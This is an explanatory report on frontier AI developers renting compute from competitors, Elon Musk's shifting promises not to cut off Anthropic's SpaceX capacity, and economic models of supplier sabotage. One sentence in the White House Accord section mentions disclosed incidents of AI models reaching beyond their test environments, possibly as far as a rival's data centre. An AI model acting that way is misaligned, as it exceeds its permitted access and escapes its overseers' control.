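# Promises not to sabotage a rival AI company, and whether a competitor would cut off another developer's compute

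## Why AI developers rent compute from their rivals

Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that AI companies use to train and run their models. A few companies, called frontier developers or labs, build the most capable models, and several of them own far less compute than they need. They rent the rest, often from companies that sell competing models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, all of which also build their own models. In July 2026 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said he would never cut Anthropic off in a way that hurt it badly. This is a non-sabotage commitment, a promise not to deliberately harm a competitor's access to the resources it needs. The value of such a promise depends first on how much the customer relies on the supplier, and Anthropic relies heavily on its suppliers.

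### Chips, megawatts and two kinds of work

Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. Nvidia sells most of them. Google designs an alternative called the tensor processing unit (TPU), and Amazon designs one called Trainium. Because some chips can do far more work than others, companies usually describe a large site by the electricity it draws rather than the number of chips it holds. Anthropic's first arrangement with SpaceX was for more than 300 megawatts at Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, according to Verdict (2026). A gigawatt, or a thousand megawatts, is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Google agreed in October 2025 to provide Anthropic with well over one gigawatt by 2026, according to Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025).

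Training a model means passing large amounts of data through it, measuring its errors and adjusting billions of internal numbers to reduce those errors, using thousands of chips that run in sync for weeks or months. Running the finished model for customers, which the industry calls inference, takes little computing per request, but requests arrive constantly and increase with sales. Training takes most of Anthropic's capacity. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including about $2.4 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.9 billion.

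That split affects how much harm a supplier could do to Anthropic. Anthropic manages its compute as a single pool for all workloads, so if it lost part of the pool, it could presumably cut research first and keep Claude running, though its new models would then be later or weaker. This is a guess from the accounts, since Anthropic has not described such a plan, and it assumes that the remaining chips could take over the serving load. If they could not, the damage would come quickly. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who may reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. Much of what Anthropic owes its suppliers, however, falls due whether or not it uses the capacity.

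### Why a developer short of capacity cannot simply build

Time is a bigger obstacle than money to Anthropic building its own data centres. At the end of June 2026 it held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to the filing passages that the newsletter thezvi quotes. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains that a new data centre can need a grid connection, upgrades to the surrounding network and new power generation. On 18 June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity in the United States, ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. Permits, lawsuits and equipment shortages add further delay. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google,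 Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports Anthropic as saying that the most advanced chips come largely from one manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which has at times been unable to meet demand.

Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, based on a forecast of customer demand. When the forecast is too low, it has to buy more at short notice. In the third quarter of 2026 it took $5 billion of compute on short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than multiyear ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links that spending to the company's move from a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter to a $567 million operating loss in the third.

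Even Google has run into the same delay. It is commonly estimated to be the largest single owner of AI compute in the world, and its parent company has committed more than $180 billion to capital spending this year (Shah, 2026, *Google to pay SpaceX $920 million monthly for AI compute hardware*). Yet on 5 June 2026 it agreed to rent about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month. A Google spokesperson called the lease "bridge capacity" for a business product that had sold faster than Google expected (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026, *SpaceX signs pre-IPO deal to provide AI computing to Google*). If Google could not build fast enough to meet a surge in demand, a developer that until recently rented nearly all its compute is much less likely to.

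Anthropic has a plan, which it calls Anthropic Direct, to lease computing capacity itself while outside partners provide the data centre's land, power and day-to-day operation. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026), citing a report in Fortune, says that the plan is partly meant to reduce Anthropic's reliance on suppliers that compete with it, and that Anthropic began signing contracts for it around 30 September 2026. Those contracts will not help much with a shortage this winter.

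### Who supplies whom at the end of 2026

The companies that rent out computing capacity are largely companies that also sell AI models. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) says that Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud together hold two-thirds of the cloud market, and that their parent companies supply, buy from, compete with and invest in their own cloud customers.

SpaceX entered the business by absorbing xAI, Musk's AI developer, in February 2026, which gave it the Colossus data centres that xAI had built to train its Grok models. xAI had made an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025. Renting out compute improves those finances considerably. Anthropic's first full monthly payment, at $1.25 billion, was larger than the $818 million that SpaceX's AI segment took in during the whole first quarter of 2026, a figure reported in News Ghana's *Google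 Rents AI Compute From SpaceX for US$920 Million* (2026). SpaceX also continues to develop its own models. In a passage of its prospectus quoted by Willison (2026), it told investors that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II, one of the two sites where it rents capacity to Anthropic.

Most public information about these contracts comes from registration statements, the disclosures companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. SpaceX published its terms in May and June 2026, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 26 October. The last column of the table names the press report for each figure. OpenAI's agreement with Oracle, a cloud company that does not build frontier models, dates from 2025.

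| Buyer | Supplier | Supplier builds rival models? | What it provides | Amount | Period | Account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | Yes | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic | Google | Yes | TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic | Amazon | Yes | Cloud capacity, including Trainium | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Tom's Hardware |
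| Anthropic | Microsoft | Yes | Nvidia GPUs | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic | Google and other TPU providers | Google does | TPUs | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Delivery 2028 to 2031 | Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic | Broadcom | No | Leased TPUs | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic | Nscale | No | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Tom's Hardware |
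| Anthropic | Lambda | No | Nvidia GPUs | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic | AMD | No | AMD GPUs | Expected to exceed $20 billion | First capacity in 2027 | Tom's Hardware |
| Google | SpaceX | Yes | About 110,000 Nvidia GPUs | About $30 billion | October 2026 to June 2029 | News Ghana |
| OpenAI | Oracle | No | Data-centre capacity | $300 billion | Five years | Observer |

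Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least the sums shown, but the SpaceX figure is a maximum, because either side may end that arrangement on 90 days' notice after an initial period. Counting the SpaceX figure in full, the contracts with these four companies add up to $389.9 billion, about half of Tom's Hardware's total of $782–807 billion for all of Anthropic's named deals. Anthropic's dependence on rivals is somewhat greater than this, since the chips it leases through Broadcom are Google's TPUs. The overall total has since risen, and by 10 November Anthropic was reporting $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, substantially all of it for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

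SpaceX's line has grown faster than any other in the table. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) described a three-year contract in May 2026. The figure had risen to up to $84.5 billion in a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus by September, and to $120.5 billion in the October filing. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which should happen in December 2026, according to the passage quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Anthropic would then be paying one competitor nearly as much as it paid for all its compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, when the bill was about $10 billion, or $3.3 billion a month.

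OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, buys compute on a similar scale. Besides the Oracle contract, it announced agreements in 2025 for six gigawatts of computing power with AMD and ten with Nvidia. Its relationship with Microsoft is the closest parallel to Anthropic's position, since Microsoft is an investor in OpenAI, its largest compute supplier and a developer of competing models. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, estimates that close to half of $34 billion in OpenAI's costs went to Microsoft, but it is a secondary source, so the proportion is somewhat uncertain.

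Amazon and Google have financial reasons to want Anthropic to do well. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in the company and Google about $23 billion, and Bloomberg calculates that their economic stakes are roughly 9% and at least 6.6%, respectively. Both also sell Claude through their cloud platforms and keep a fee, as Microsoft does. Sales through the three platforms made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. If Amazon or Google crippled Anthropic, it would therefore lose a customer, a product to sell and part of its investment. But selling Claude also gives each company more leverage over Anthropic, because it controls a sales channel as well as the computers Anthropic rents.

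### What Anthropic tells investors about these suppliers

Anthropic describes the cloud companies to prospective shareholders as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". In its draft prospectus, it warns that its business could suffer if outside suppliers' compute were "curtailed, repriced, or terminated", according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026). It also admits there that relying on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and "adversely affect our access to compute", according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

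The cloud companies handle Claude's billing, so they can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, and Anthropic thinks this knowledge could influence how they allocate compute. They could also put their own models ahead of Claude in pricing, platform placement or access to capacity. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* includes this among the five risks it highlights. Although Anthropic has software that distributes work across four families of chip, it still expects a move to other providers to be "costly" and "time-consuming".

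These passages are better read as evidence of the position Anthropic believes it is in than as accusations against its suppliers. Securities law gives companies a strong reason to list every serious risk they can foresee, and Anthropic does not report in any of the warnings that a supplier has restricted its capacity in order to favour the supplier's own models. The press accounts link the warning about competing incentives mainly to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but the sentence about curtailed or terminated compute covers third parties in general, and SpaceX is now one of the largest.

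### What a non-sabotage commitment covers

A non-sabotage commitment covers deliberate harm to something a competitor needs to operate. Colossus's operator would break such a commitment if it tried to win over Claude's customers by switching off the machines Anthropic uses, but not if a power failure there hurt Anthropic.

The promise not to sabotage a rival doesn't rule out ordinary competition, even when it hurts the rival. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which it says costs about 40% less per task than its predecessor. A release like that can take business from Grok or Gemini, but it doesn't reduce xAI's or Google's ability to train and run their models. SpaceX could make the same promise and still try to beat Claude on quality and price.

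Declining to supply a rival in the first place is also different from cutting it off. Shah recalls that Musk had once indicated he would keep Colossus II for xAI's own work. If he had, Anthropic would have gone without capacity it wanted but lost nothing it already had. Once a customer has signed a contract, moved its workloads and turned down other offers, withdrawal leaves it worse off than if the supplier had refused at the start. Some cases are less clear. A supplier might honour every existing contract but give all its new chips to its own models, or let a lease run out and ask twice the price to renew it. Whether either counts as sabotage depends on exactly what the supplier promised and why it acted.

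A non-sabotage commitment also differs from an agreement to slow AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for developers to slow the pace at which they improve their models. An agreement to do so would restrict what each company does with its own models, while a non-sabotage commitment restricts what a company does to another company's. Two developers could both keep a non-sabotage commitment while improving their models as fast as their chips allowed. If anything, the commitment helps the customer maintain its pace by protecting its supply of compute.

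ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, observed that the SpaceX contract raises the wider issue of how competition is affected when a company supplies a critical input to its own rival. The issue is more immediate for Anthropic, because SpaceX can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice after the initial period. If it did, its own Grok models could pick up some of the customers that Claude lost. What stops a supplier from cutting off a customer it competes with?

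## What has been promised about rivals' compute

Musk's own word is one restraint on SpaceX. He spoke publicly about taking back computing capacity from Anthropic three times between May and July 2026 and again in November, and his position shifted somewhat each time.

### What Musk said between May and November 2026

SpaceX and Anthropic announced the lease of Colossus 1 on 6 May 2026. Three months earlier, Musk had called Claude "misanthropic and evil", but he now wrote on X that he had spent time with senior people at Anthropic and was impressed. He said he was comfortable with the lease because SpaceX had already moved its own training to Colossus II. He soon added that SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies that took the right steps to make their AI good for humanity, much as it launches satellites for competitors, but he reserved "the right to reclaim the compute" if their AI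 "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, quotes these posts and presumes that Musk himself would decide what counts as harm.

The reservation may not be contractually binding. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, points out that Musk made it in a reply on X, that it was not in the press release, and that it was unclear whether it was in the contract. Euronews (2026) noted that Musk also did not say how much harm to humanity would trigger it. Some of Claude's many users misuse it, so a supplier looking for a reason to invoke the reservation could probably find one.

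Three weeks later, someone on X called the deal a three-year agreement. SpaceX had just filed to sell shares to the public, and its filing described monthly payments from Anthropic through May 2029. Musk replied that SpaceX had committed to only 180 days, after which either side could end the lease on 90 days' notice. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term. "We won't leave them hanging and will provide a reasonable off-ramp," he wrote, but he added that SpaceX might need the capacity back if compute became very scarce. The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* dates the post to 28 May, and The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* dates it to 27 May.

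The Next Web interprets the agreement's short term as a way for SpaceX to take the machines back if it needs more of them to train Grok. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Is Already Preparing to Evict Anthropic from SpaceX’s Data Center* suggests Musk may have wanted to give the impression that SpaceX would soon need the chips for a major AI project of its own. Both are guesses about his motives. The post gave Anthropic its first real assurance, the off-ramp, but it also added scarcity as a reason for taking the machines back, which is much more likely to arise than the existing reason, harm.

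The promise that drew the most attention came on 9 July, the day after SpaceX released Grok 4.5. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk made a striking reversal in his public stance on Anthropic* reports that an X user had claimed SpaceX now had a model able to compete with Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and that Musk could cripple Anthropic by ending its lease. Musk replied that he had been "clearly wrong" about Anthropic, which he called the current leader in AI. "I would never cut them off in a way that hurt them badly," he added, "even as a competitor." He cited Tesla's patents, its charging network and SpaceX's satellite launches as evidence that he usually treats rivals this way. Star-Telegram's *Elon Musk says he was wrong about Anthropic* prints the whole post and dates it 10 July, but Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026) reported it on the afternoon of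 9 July.

Musk discussed the contracts again on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, in an interview with the New York Times columnist Andrew Ross Sorkin. He said he would end them if he felt that Anthropic was doing "something really terrible for the world", according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Names 2 Anthropic Favorites Ahead Of Its IPO*. This largely confirms Willison's guess about who would judge, since the test is now what Musk feels. It is also wider than his May reservation, which concerned the actions of a customer's AI, because it applies to anything Anthropic might do. He evidently doesn't think his July promise removed the exception for harm.

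### What the July promise rules out

In July, Musk ruled out cutting Anthropic off "in a way that hurt them badly", but he did not promise to keep supplying it. His words can be read as a limit on either the manner of a cut-off or its result. On the first reading, SpaceX will not end the service abruptly, while on the second it will not end the service at all if Anthropic would suffer badly. The difference hardly matters while other capacity is easy to find, because a customer with a few months' warning can move. It matters a great deal in a shortage, when Anthropic might suffer badly even if SpaceX ended the service considerately. The first reading fits better with the "reasonable off-ramp" of late May, and it is the safer one for Anthropic to plan on.

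Because the promise is tied to harm, it also covers more when a customer relies heavily on the compute and less when the customer has prepared to lose it. Anthropic has contracted for far more of SpaceX's capacity than it had in July, so losing it would hurt more. But Andrew Moore, a former head of Google Cloud AI, told Roytburg that Anthropic would have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead. The better those plans are, the more abruptly SpaceX could end the lease without hurting Anthropic badly.

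Musk did not say who would decide how much damage a cut-off had done. Anthropic would have an incentive to call it severe, and SpaceX to call it manageable. He also did not offer any compensation if he broke his word. He left it unclear whether "never" would outlast the present contracts or cover capacity that Anthropic rents later.

The promise is also personal. In May Musk wrote "we", for SpaceX, but in July he wrote "I" and explained that hurting a competitor this way was not his style. That describes how he expects to behave, but it does not commit a successor, and Musk himself could change his mind. In five months he went from calling Anthropic's models evil to calling the company the leader in AI. Gene Munster, managing partner of the investment firm Deepwater Asset Management, gave the deal an 80% chance of still existing after two years, and told Roytburg that his doubts were less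 about any provision than about the person in charge of it.

Musk volunteered the statement in a reply to a stranger on X, so it would be unfair to expect the precision of a contract. By saying "even as a competitor", he went further than in his earlier statements and disclaimed the motive that Anthropic has most reason to fear. But that motive is hard to separate from the scarcity he mentioned in May. If SpaceX runs short of chips because it is training a larger Grok, it is short partly because it is competing with Anthropic. Musk had also defended the original lease by saying that SpaceX trained its models elsewhere, but that separation ended when Anthropic took capacity at Colossus II.

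### Four ways Anthropic could lose its capacity

Four cases show how much the May and July statements would protect Anthropic. SpaceX might switch off the machines without warning, give 90 days' notice during a shortage, decline to renew the contracts when they expire, or demand twice the price.

| Case | Early May: may reclaim compute if AI harms humanity | Late May: off-ramp, but might need it back | 9 July: never in a way that hurts badly |
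| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate shutdown | Allows it if Musk decides that Claude has harmed humanity | Rules it out | Almost certainly rules it out |
| 90 days' notice in a shortage | Does not address it | Allows it, if 90 days is a reasonable off-ramp | Depends on whether Musk meant the manner or the result |
| Non-renewal | Does not address it | Allows it | Probably allows it |
| Doubled price | Does not address it directly | Does not address it | Allows it on the wording alone |

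The July promise offers the most protection against an immediate shutdown. Colossus 1 alone holds more than 220,000 GPUs, and losing them overnight would hurt Anthropic badly. The remaining risk comes from the exception for harm, because Musk did not mention notice when he first reserved the right to reclaim the compute. In November he described the agreements as short-term deals that either party could terminate, which suggests he would use the ordinary notice clause, though he did not say he would wait the full 90 days.

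Notice from SpaceX during a shortage is more plausible and harder to judge. Anthropic would have 90 days to replace one of its largest suppliers while other developers were also looking for chips, so it would probably have to go without some of the capacity for a while. SpaceX, which would still control the machines, could say that it had provided an off-ramp, as Musk promised in May. Anthropic could answer that the cut-off had hurt it badly, which Musk promised in July would never happen. Both companies would have a case, because Musk has not said that the later promise replaced the earlier warning.

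Non-renewal is less of a threat because Anthropic knows when the contracts expire. A supplier that lets a contract run out also has not cut its customer off in the ordinary sense. But if SpaceX let Anthropic expect a renewal and then withdrew the offer a week before the contracts ended, the effect would be close to that of a sudden shutdown.

SpaceX could double the price of Anthropic's compute without shutting off any machines. At full delivery, this would cost Anthropic another $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year. SpaceX could not simply impose the increase in the middle of a contract, but once it is free to give notice, it could make Anthropic choose between paying the new price and leaving. If Anthropic left, SpaceX could claim not to have cut it off. Doubling the price would keep to the letter of Musk's promise, but it would contradict the example he gave in the same July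 post, where he boasted that SpaceX launches competing satellite systems without raising its price or imposing unfair terms.

### OpenAI's Charter and the White House Accord

OpenAI made a more generous, written commitment. In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". AGI roughly means AI that can do most work as well as people can. OpenAI gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and left the details to case-by-case agreements.

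A company that kept this promise would give up the race and help its competitor finish, which goes well beyond leaving the competitor's compute alone. It might lend the competitor chips, although the Charter does not mention compute. OpenAI made the commitment as an organisation, so it doesn't depend on who runs the company, and outsiders could at least argue about whether its trigger has been met. But it applies only near the end of the race, and only to a project whose values OpenAI approves of. Until then, OpenAI could interfere with a rival's compute without breaching the clause, though it has less opportunity to do so than SpaceX or Google because it mainly buys compute.

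The clause is now in doubt. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a new set of principles, *Our principles*, in April 2026. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) compares them with the Charter and concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside for a safer project. It also quotes a blog post from the same month in which Altman argued for sharing the technology broadly so that nobody holds "the ring", an aim that fits poorly with helping one project reach AGI first. Under one of the new principles, adaptability, OpenAI explicitly reserves the right to change course, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles*. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in mid-August, with the clause intact, but a competitor would be unwise to rely on it given the new principles.

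President Trump and executives from six companies, including Musk for xAI, Amodei for Anthropic and Sundar Pichai for Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The signatories included several compute suppliers and their customers. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the accord has four layers of control: each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (how far they behave as intended), have an internal team check that the controls work, have an external auditor assess them, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole system. These duties all concern a company's own models, so SpaceX could fulfil them and still end Anthropic's lease.

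The accord's closest provision to a non-sabotage promise asks companies to ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments, and such a model could reach a rival's data centre. The provision would not cover an executive who deliberately withdrew a customer's capacity. The accord is also voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. Amazon and Microsoft, which both supply Anthropic, are not among the six companies.

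Anthropic has made a smaller gesture towards a competitor, SpaceX, which owns the coding tool Cursor. After OpenAI moved to cut off Cursor's access to its models, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company would increase the compute supporting Claude inside Cursor, according to the newsletter The State of AI. In the newsletter's account, Brown did not promise to maintain that supply.

### What a complete commitment would contain

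Anthropic could rely on Musk's promise only if SpaceX specified in writing what the promise covers, what exceptions it allows, how much notice SpaceX must give, who judges disputes, and what the penalty is for a breach.

"Hurt them badly" is a poor test of what the promise covers because the two companies would disagree about it. Both can measure how much capacity SpaceX delivers, so a written commitment could set a minimum and treat any unexplained shortfall as a breach, whether SpaceX had switched machines off, slowed them down or delivered new ones late. It could also fix the price, or a formula for changing it, to deal with the demand for double the price. It would need to bind SpaceX itself and any later owner of the data centres.

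Some exceptions are unavoidable. No supplier would agree to serve a customer that had stopped paying, and none can promise to keep machines running through a power failure or against a government order. Musk's two exceptions, for scarcity and for harm, would need tighter limits. SpaceX could agree to share the loss in a shortage, so that if it had to free a fifth of a site for another use, Grok and Claude would each lose a fifth of their machines there. This would prevent SpaceX from using a shortage as a pretext to move chips from Claude to Grok. The harm exception could depend on a finding by a government agency or an outside evaluator that both companies accept, rather than on Musk's own judgment.

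The right length of notice depends on how long it takes to find other capacity. Anthropic usually buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and 90 days is between a sixth and a quarter of that. SpaceX could give longer notice or withdraw the capacity in stages. Withdrawing the original 300 megawatts at Colossus 1 at 25 megawatts a month would take a year, which would give Anthropic time to look for replacements.

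A judge would have to be independent of both companies and work fast, since a ruling a year after a shutdown would not bring back lost customers. The simplest arrangement is for SpaceX to keep the machines on until an arbitrator has decided. But SpaceX should not have to wait in a real safety emergency, so the exception for harm might let it suspend service first, provided the arbitrator ruled within days.

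The penalty would need to exceed what SpaceX expected to gain from breaking the commitment. Returning a few months' rent might not be enough if Grok had won customers who would stay for years. Agreeing on a sum in advance would spare the companies an argument over how many sales Anthropic had lost. But if the sum were very large, SpaceX would either refuse to sign or charge more for the capacity.

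SpaceX has reasons to resist most of this. According to Musk, it wanted the short term, and a complete commitment would take away the flexibility it was after. Anthropic would also have to give something up, because it can leave on the same notice. Sorkin told Musk in November that Anthropic had apparently told some investors it might leave. Musk thought that unlikely, and said Anthropic had told him it would most probably want another ten gigawatts from SpaceX, more than thirty times the original lease. If Anthropic does want that much, it could ask for firmer protection, and SpaceX could ask it to promise to keep paying in return.

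## Ways to harm a rival's compute supply and limits on the damage

Musk promised never to cut Anthropic off in a way that hurt it badly, but that promise doesn't cover the harm SpaceX could do while still supplying compute. SpaceX could deliver new machines late, make repairs slowly or give Anthropic the slower network links. None of these would do as much damage in a day as a shutdown, but they would be much harder to prove.

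### From a shutdown to slow repairs

The table starts with the methods that a customer would notice most easily.

| Method | What the customer would see | Could it prove intent? | Does a promise "not to cut off" cover it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shutdown | Machines stop responding | Usually, unless the supplier can point to a fault or an emergency | Yes |
| Notice of termination | A letter with an end date | The decision is plainly deliberate, but the motive may stay hidden | Probably, though the supplier may call it an orderly exit |
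| Non-renewal | No new offer, or a late refusal | Rarely, since the supplier needs no reason | Doubtful |
| Higher prices | A larger quote | Hard if market prices are rising too | No, unless the price amounts to a refusal |
| Late delivery | Fewer machines than agreed on the due date | Hard, because builders often miss dates | No |
| Lower priority for repairs and new chips | Longer repairs and older chips | Only with data on how the supplier treats its own models | No |
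| Poorer service | Slow or interrupted work | Very hard | No |

Even a supplier that openly gives notice can say it needs the chips itself, and the customer would probably need internal documents to disprove this. If a contract is not renewed, outsiders may not know which side declined to renew. On 11 November, a summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts circulated on X. It claimed that the SpaceX contract would not run past the middle of 2027. Neither company confirmed it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. If the lease ended then, each company could plausibly claim that the other had lost interest.

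Anthropic could check a price increase against what other customers pay. Google's lease from SpaceX works out to about $8,400 per GPU per month, so a much higher quote for similar chips would look suspicious. But compute prices rise in a shortage, and SpaceX could answer that it was charging the market rate.

Late delivery is weak evidence of sabotage, because construction delays are common. In September 2026 Oracle cited force majeure, a contract provision that excuses a company from performing because of events outside its control. Raimonde's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks* reports that environmental groups and regulatory setbacks had complicated Oracle's efforts to secure power for a New Mexico campus that is supposed to serve OpenAI. Oracle builds no frontier models, so it had no obvious reason to hold OpenAI back. But a supplier that competes with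 its customer could give the same explanation while stalling on purpose.

If SpaceX falls behind in adding data centre capacity, it will have to leave Anthropic, Google or Grok short of compute. It reported 1.7 gigawatts of capacity on 30 September and aimed for nearly 2.2 by the end of October, but by 24 November it had not confirmed whether it had met that target, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*. Google's lease was due to start in October, and Anthropic expects the last of its contracted capacity in December.

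Slow repairs are harder to spot because machines often break. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training run on 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about 78% of them attributed to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. At that rate, the 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 would have about 80 hardware faults a day. If each fault disabled a server with eight GPUs and SpaceX took a day to repair it, about 650 GPUs would be idle at any one time. If repairs took ten days, about 6,500 would be idle, or 3% of the site. The loss could be larger, because the GPUs in a training run work in step and the whole run waits for the slowest. Anthropic would notice the lost time, but to show that SpaceX had caused it deliberately, it would have to know how quickly SpaceX repairs the servers that run Grok.

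A supplier can also keep the newest chips for itself. According to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Anthropic warns investors that its cloud suppliers' knowledge of its compute requirements "could inform their competitive strategies". A supplier that knows a customer is planning a large training run also knows when a delay would do the most harm.

Poor service is the easiest harm to explain away. Before Anthropic arrived, SpaceX's own staff struggled with Colossus 1's ageing network, its mix of Nvidia chip generations, and latency (delays in passing data) when they tried to connect it to two campuses more than ten miles away (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). If Claude ran slowly there, Anthropic would struggle to tell deliberate neglect from an old network. Companies have difficulty tracing such faults even in systems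 they run themselves. In August and September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse, and Anthropic needed weeks to find and fix them all (Anthropic, 2025, *A postmortem of three recent issues*).

### Why a supplier might degrade a rival's service

Economists studied this problem in the telephone industry, where local companies owned the lines into people's homes and long-distance carriers paid to use them. A local company that also sold long-distance calls had a reason to give the other carriers worse connections. Economists call this sabotage, or non-price discrimination.

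Economides (1998), in *The incentive for non-price discrimination by an input monopolist*, modelled a company that is the only supplier of an input and competes, through a subsidiary, with the businesses that buy it. Lowering the input's quality raises those businesses' costs, so they sell less and buy less of the input, while the subsidiary sells more. In his model, the subsidiary gains more than the supplier loses on the input, and the supplier does best by degrading quality until its rivals leave the market.

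That result depends on a monopoly over the input and on companies that compete by choosing how much to sell. SpaceX has no such monopoly, but a shortage would bring it closer to one because Anthropic could not quickly buy the same capacity elsewhere. Mandy (2000) reviewed the early models in *Killing the Goose That May Have Laid the Golden Egg* and found that the incentive can disappear if the supplier earns a high margin on the input or if its subsidiary is much less efficient than its rivals. SpaceX probably does earn a high margin, since Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* describes the lease as a high-margin source of revenue from chips that Grok's users had never fully used.

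A supplier that can set its own price has less reason to sabotage its rivals, because a higher price burdens them just as poor quality does and also brings in money. Beard, Kaserman and Mayo (2001), in *Regulation, Vertical Integration and Sabotage*, found that a dominant supplier gains nothing by degrading its rivals' input when its price is unregulated. The incentive to sabotage appears when a regulator holds the price down far enough.

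No regulator sets the price of compute, but a long contract can fix it for years. If the market price then doubled, the supplier could not charge more and would have more to gain by neglecting the customer's machines. SpaceX will soon be able to give notice and ask for a higher price, whereas Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable, according to Infobae. By this reasoning, Anthropic should worry more about price increases from SpaceX and more about slow repairs from the other three.

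Whether sabotage is profitable also depends on the type of harm. Mandy and Sappington (2007), in *Incentives for sabotage in vertically related industries*, found that raising a rival's costs is typically profitable, whether companies compete on quantity or on price. Making the rival's product less attractive is often profitable when they compete on quantity, but usually not when they compete on price, because the rival cuts its price to keep its customers and the supplier's subsidiary has to respond. Mandy and Sappington also found that the incentive to sabotage does not rise or fall steadily as the competing products become more alike.

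SpaceX could raise Anthropic's costs by forcing it to replace capacity at short notice. It could also make Claude less attractive by slowing its answers, but Anthropic might then cut its prices and take business from Grok. A price cut is unlikely at the moment, though. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic has told investors that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more demand than it can serve. A company in that position has little reason to lower its prices, so if it lost chips it would mostly sell less. This is closer to competition on quantity, where sabotage is more often profitable.

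These models describe telephone networks with one dominant supplier and fairly settled technology, so they are more useful for judging when a customer should be suspicious than for predicting what SpaceX will do. As a practical check, telephone regulators made local companies report how long they took to repair their rivals' lines and their own. Anthropic could ask SpaceX to report repair times for Claude's servers and Grok's in the same way.

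### Buying scarce supplies first

Even a company that has never supplied a rival with compute can reduce the rival's supply by buying chips, memory or data-centre space first, or by paying a seller not to deal with anyone else. Krattenmaker and Salop (1986) explained in *Anticompetitive Exclusion* that if one buyer ties up enough of the supply, its rivals have to bid against each other for the rest and pay more. The tactic fails if other sellers can easily expand, but makers of advanced chips and memory need years to build new factories.

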